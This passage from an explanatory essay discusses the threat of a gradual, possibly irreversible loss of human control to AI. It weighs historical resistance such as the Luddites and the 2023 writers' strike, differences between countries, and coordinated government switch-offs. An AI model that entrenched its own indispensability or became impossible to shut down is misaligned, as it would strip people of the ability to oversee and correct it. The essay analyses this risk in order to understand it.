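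Jedlička's main objection is that people in these scenarios hardly react, and the only feedback makes the problem worse. Jedlička expects organised resistance, and cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Displaced professionals might organise better than either group. Because countries differ in their laws and politics, Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely, and expects AI's future to branch and sometimes reverse.

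The objection works against anyone who treats the slide as inevitable. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites. Hollywood's writers had more success in 2023, when they struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI, largely because the studios still needed them. Resistance of this kind is strongest early on, while people's work is still necessary, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the decline until they had given up their authority. Researchers have yet to find the thresholds.

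Differences between countries could also help, because a country that kept people in charge would be a rival outside the system and an example for everyone else. But it would have to stay strong enough to survive, which might be difficult if its neighbours became much richer by automating everything.

A gradual loss of control to AI would have no ruler defending it. It would persist mainly because any company or country that took back its decisions alone would fall behind the others. But a government that everybody still obeys can sometimes move them all at once, as Sweden's did when it switched its drivers from the left side of the road to the right. The loss of control would be reversible, though with some sacrifice, as long as some government or group of governments could do the same for AI. It would become irreversible if every such government or group relied on the AI systems it needed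 to switch off, and nobody was left who could do those systems' work.
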